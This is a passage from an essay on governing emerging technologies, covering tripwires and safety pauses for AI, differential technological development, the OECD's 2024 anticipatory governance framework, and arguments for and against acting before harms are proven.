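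Self-acceleration leaves little time to respond, so the response has to be ready in advance. Tripwires, such as the capability thresholds that AI companies use, are meant to ensure this. They have to be set early enough to leave time for the response. If a response takes a year and AI's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the response has to begin when models can handle tasks about a tenth as long as the dangerous ones. If each doubling takes only 0.8 times as long as the last, it has to begin when they can handle tasks about a thirtieth as long. A tripwire set that early will sometimes stop work that would have been harmless, and developers will then want to move it.

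*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares equally long pauses for safety research at different points in AI development. If the research is equally productive throughout and its results still apply to later models, pausing first is best, because the research then makes more of the development safer. A later pause can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and early findings would have gone out of date. Even then, the models might already be so capable that pausing is itself dangerous. This is an argument against some developers' stated plans to slow down once their models are good enough to help with safety, but it is not decisive, since AI is already doing some alignment research.

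Because AI shows all five conditions to some degree, it needs several of these responses at once, and they can conflict. Publishing model weights reduces entrenchment by giving users an alternative to the largest companies, but it also spreads the technology to people inspectors cannot monitor. Concentrating the most capable models in a few closely inspected companies would make verification easier but entrench those companies further. A reasonable compromise may be to encourage competition among models well below the danger thresholds and restrict the copying of models above them.

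### Speeding up what makes technology safer

Followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi, who lived more than 2,000 years ago, tried to discourage wars of conquest by teaching cities how to withstand a siege. Sandberg suggests that this may be the earliest attempt to reduce the harm of some technologies by advancing others. Nick Bostrom named the general idea *differential technological development*. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, including Sandberg, turned it into a principle for research policy, which is that policy should speed up technologies that reduce the risks from other technologies and delay those that increase risk.

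Three kinds of technology can help:

- *Safety technologies* modify the risky technology itself. Since the 1960s, for example, electronic locks have made it harder to use an American nuclear weapon without authorisation.
- *Defensive technologies* reduce the harm without changing its source, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
- *Substitute technologies* provide the same benefit with less risk, as the replacements for CFCs did.

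The order in which technologies arrive matters because the danger is greatest after a risky technology appears and before its remedy does. Suppose a new method of making viruses carries a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until a broad vaccine exists. If the vaccine comes four years after the method, the total chance is about 8 per cent. Developing the vaccine two years sooner or delaying the method by two years would each cut this to about 4 per cent. Speeding up the vaccine is usually much easier politically, because researchers welcome new funding but resist new limits.

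Solar power is Sandberg's main evidence that governments and firms can speed up the development of a substitute. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so after ten doublings a panel costs about a tenth as much. Early buyers therefore make the technology cheaper for later ones. The Manhattan Project is a worse guide, because few safety technologies will get a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

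Having several possible funders also helps a useful technology get support, because only one of them needs to recognise its value. If five funders each independently have a 30 per cent chance of seeing the value of a safety technology, the chance that at least one supports it is 83 per cent. However, when any one actor can do harm alone, the outcome depends on the most mistaken one, so more funders also raise the chance that someone supports a dangerous project that looks like a safety project.

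Telling the two apart can be very hard. Hiram Maxim said his machine gun would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radar waves, and military censors let him publish because they saw no use for his work. American engineers translated his book and used it to design a stealth bomber. This is even harder with AI, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to a criminal and more profitable to its developer.

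Sandberg thinks such judgements are more reliable when the danger follows from a technology's defining features, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. For example, people could tell that nuclear weapons would be far more destructive than ordinary ones because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. He expects the approach to work worst for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and often indirect. This counts against applying it to AI as a whole, but it may still suit narrower tools such as better tests for dangerous capabilities.

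A helpful technology also has to work in practice. American commanders resented the locks on nuclear weapons, and according to one account Sandberg cites, they may have set the codes to all zeros. Encryption that can resist quantum computers is one of his clearest examples of a defence developed ahead of the threat. The American National Security Agency, Google and others have been racing to deploy it before quantum computers can break the encryption now in use. Starting early gives them time to find and fix weaknesses in the new methods while less depends on them.

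### The OECD's framework

Governments have tried to turn these ideas into general guidance. In April 2024 science ministers meeting in Paris endorsed the OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024), which has five elements:

- *Guiding values*: governments and researchers decide which values a technology should serve, and build them into funding, design and regulation.
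- *Strategic intelligence*: officials scan for new technologies, study possible futures and assess the likely effects.
- *Stakeholder engagement*: the public, scientists and companies take part early, without letting the loudest interests dominate.
- *Agile regulation*: regulators test rules on a small scale, revise them regularly and use voluntary standards alongside laws.
- *International cooperation*: countries share evidence and develop common principles and technical standards.

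The second and third elements closely resemble the foresight and engagement that nanotechnology scholars had promoted. The fourth adds regulators who can require changes, which the scholars' version lacked. But the framework is not binding, and none of its elements gives anyone the authority to stop a technology. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, called it "rather high-level and abstract" and pointed out that China, which sent representatives to Paris, did not endorse it. The lack of China's endorsement matters most for technologies driven by rivalry.

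Much of the evidence that anyone uses the framework comes from the OECD itself. It has applied the five elements in a toolkit for carrying out its 2019 neurotechnology recommendation, and used them in *Steering AI's future* to sort existing AI initiatives.

A 2026 OECD review of synthetic biology policy in member countries is more informative. The OECD found ethics advisory bodies, foresight exercises, public consultations and trial regulations that were consistent with the framework, but it also found that "implementation remains uneven". Many countries had written the principles into their strategies but not fully into their policies, and many engaged the public only occasionally. The OECD concludes that governments already have plenty of instruments and that the harder task is making them work together.

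Governments were holding consultations and setting up ethics bodies long before 2024, so a policy can be consistent with the framework without being a result of it. The review also mentions early uptake in the European Commission's research policy, citing a single Commission publication. A grant that officials refused or a product that engineers redesigned because of the framework would be much better evidence. For now, it is reasonable to treat the framework as a checklist that may help a willing government remember what to do.

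### Objections to acting early

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a strong case that they will cause serious harm. In a 2018 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he called anticipatory governance a new name for the precautionary principle, which he describes as the belief that innovators should have to prove their products harmless first. He complained that its advocates call for action but "rarely provide a detailed blueprint", and expected societies to adapt and "muddle through" as they have before.

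The complaint about vagueness is partly fair, and it applies to the OECD's framework. Thierer's default also works well for most inventions. If a new app or kitchen appliance does harm, people usually find out soon, and its maker can withdraw it. In the table, deploying such a product at once is worth 88, more than any amount of study would achieve.

His case is much weaker for irreversible steps. Societies did muddle through with leaded petrol, though only after two generations of children had breathed the lead, but they could not do so in the same way with a mirror bacterium. The burden of proof should therefore move to the developer only when a mistake would be irreversible, which would leave most innovation free of any permission requirement.

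The precautionary principle has the opposite weakness. In its strict form, it counts the harm from acting but ignores the harm from delay. Nobody can prove that a technology will never do harm, so a regulator who demanded such proof in the worked example would block the technology forever and get nothing, even though deploying it blindly is worth 60. Cautious officials are also seldom blamed for the benefits people miss, because those people are harder to identify than the people a product injures.

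Option value corrects this by counting what is lost through delay. With a 10 per cent chance of harm, waiting a year to learn the truth is worthwhile only if it sacrifices less than about 33 of the 100. If the technology treats a disease that kills many people, the loss could easily be greater, and the right choice might be to use it despite the risk. Anyone who proposes a moratorium should therefore say what researchers will learn during it, how long that will take, and who will go without the technology in the meantime.

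Acting early also shifts power from voters to experts. Parson wants regulators to control risky research before the evidence is strong, and to tighten or loosen the controls as they learn. That requires giving technically competent bodies more authority, including some say over which technologies the rules cover, a decision legislators normally make. He calls this a real but incremental shift from democratic towards technocratic processes, and accepts that it raises hard questions about accountability and about how companies could appeal.

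Waiting is not necessarily more democratic, because engineers and investors then make the early choices, and voters have no say in those either. But experts can all make the same mistake, or depend on the industry they assess, as Kehoe did for forty years. Collingridge thought expert advisers tended to be too optimistic and to serve the large organisations that hired them.

Elected bodies can keep some of the power if they separate questions of fact from questions of value. Experts can best estimate whether the chance of harm is 1 per cent or 10, but they have no special authority to decide that the harm counts for 300 and the benefit for 100, or that villagers should bear a risk so that a company can profit. A legislature could decide those matters in advance, specify what evidence would justify tightening or lifting a restriction, and make the restriction expire unless members vote to renew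 it. The Montreal Protocol works somewhat like this, since scientific panels report on the ozone layer and member states vote on the limits. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed in 1976 that laypeople can also handle a technical question within months.

Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge wanted to go further and share power among the affected groups, giving each a veto. They note that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected. The scope of the veto matters just as much. Letting groups block irreversible steps would protect people who might otherwise have to live with someone else's mistake, but if the Ethyl Corporation had been able to block restrictions, it could have kept lead in petrol indefinitely.
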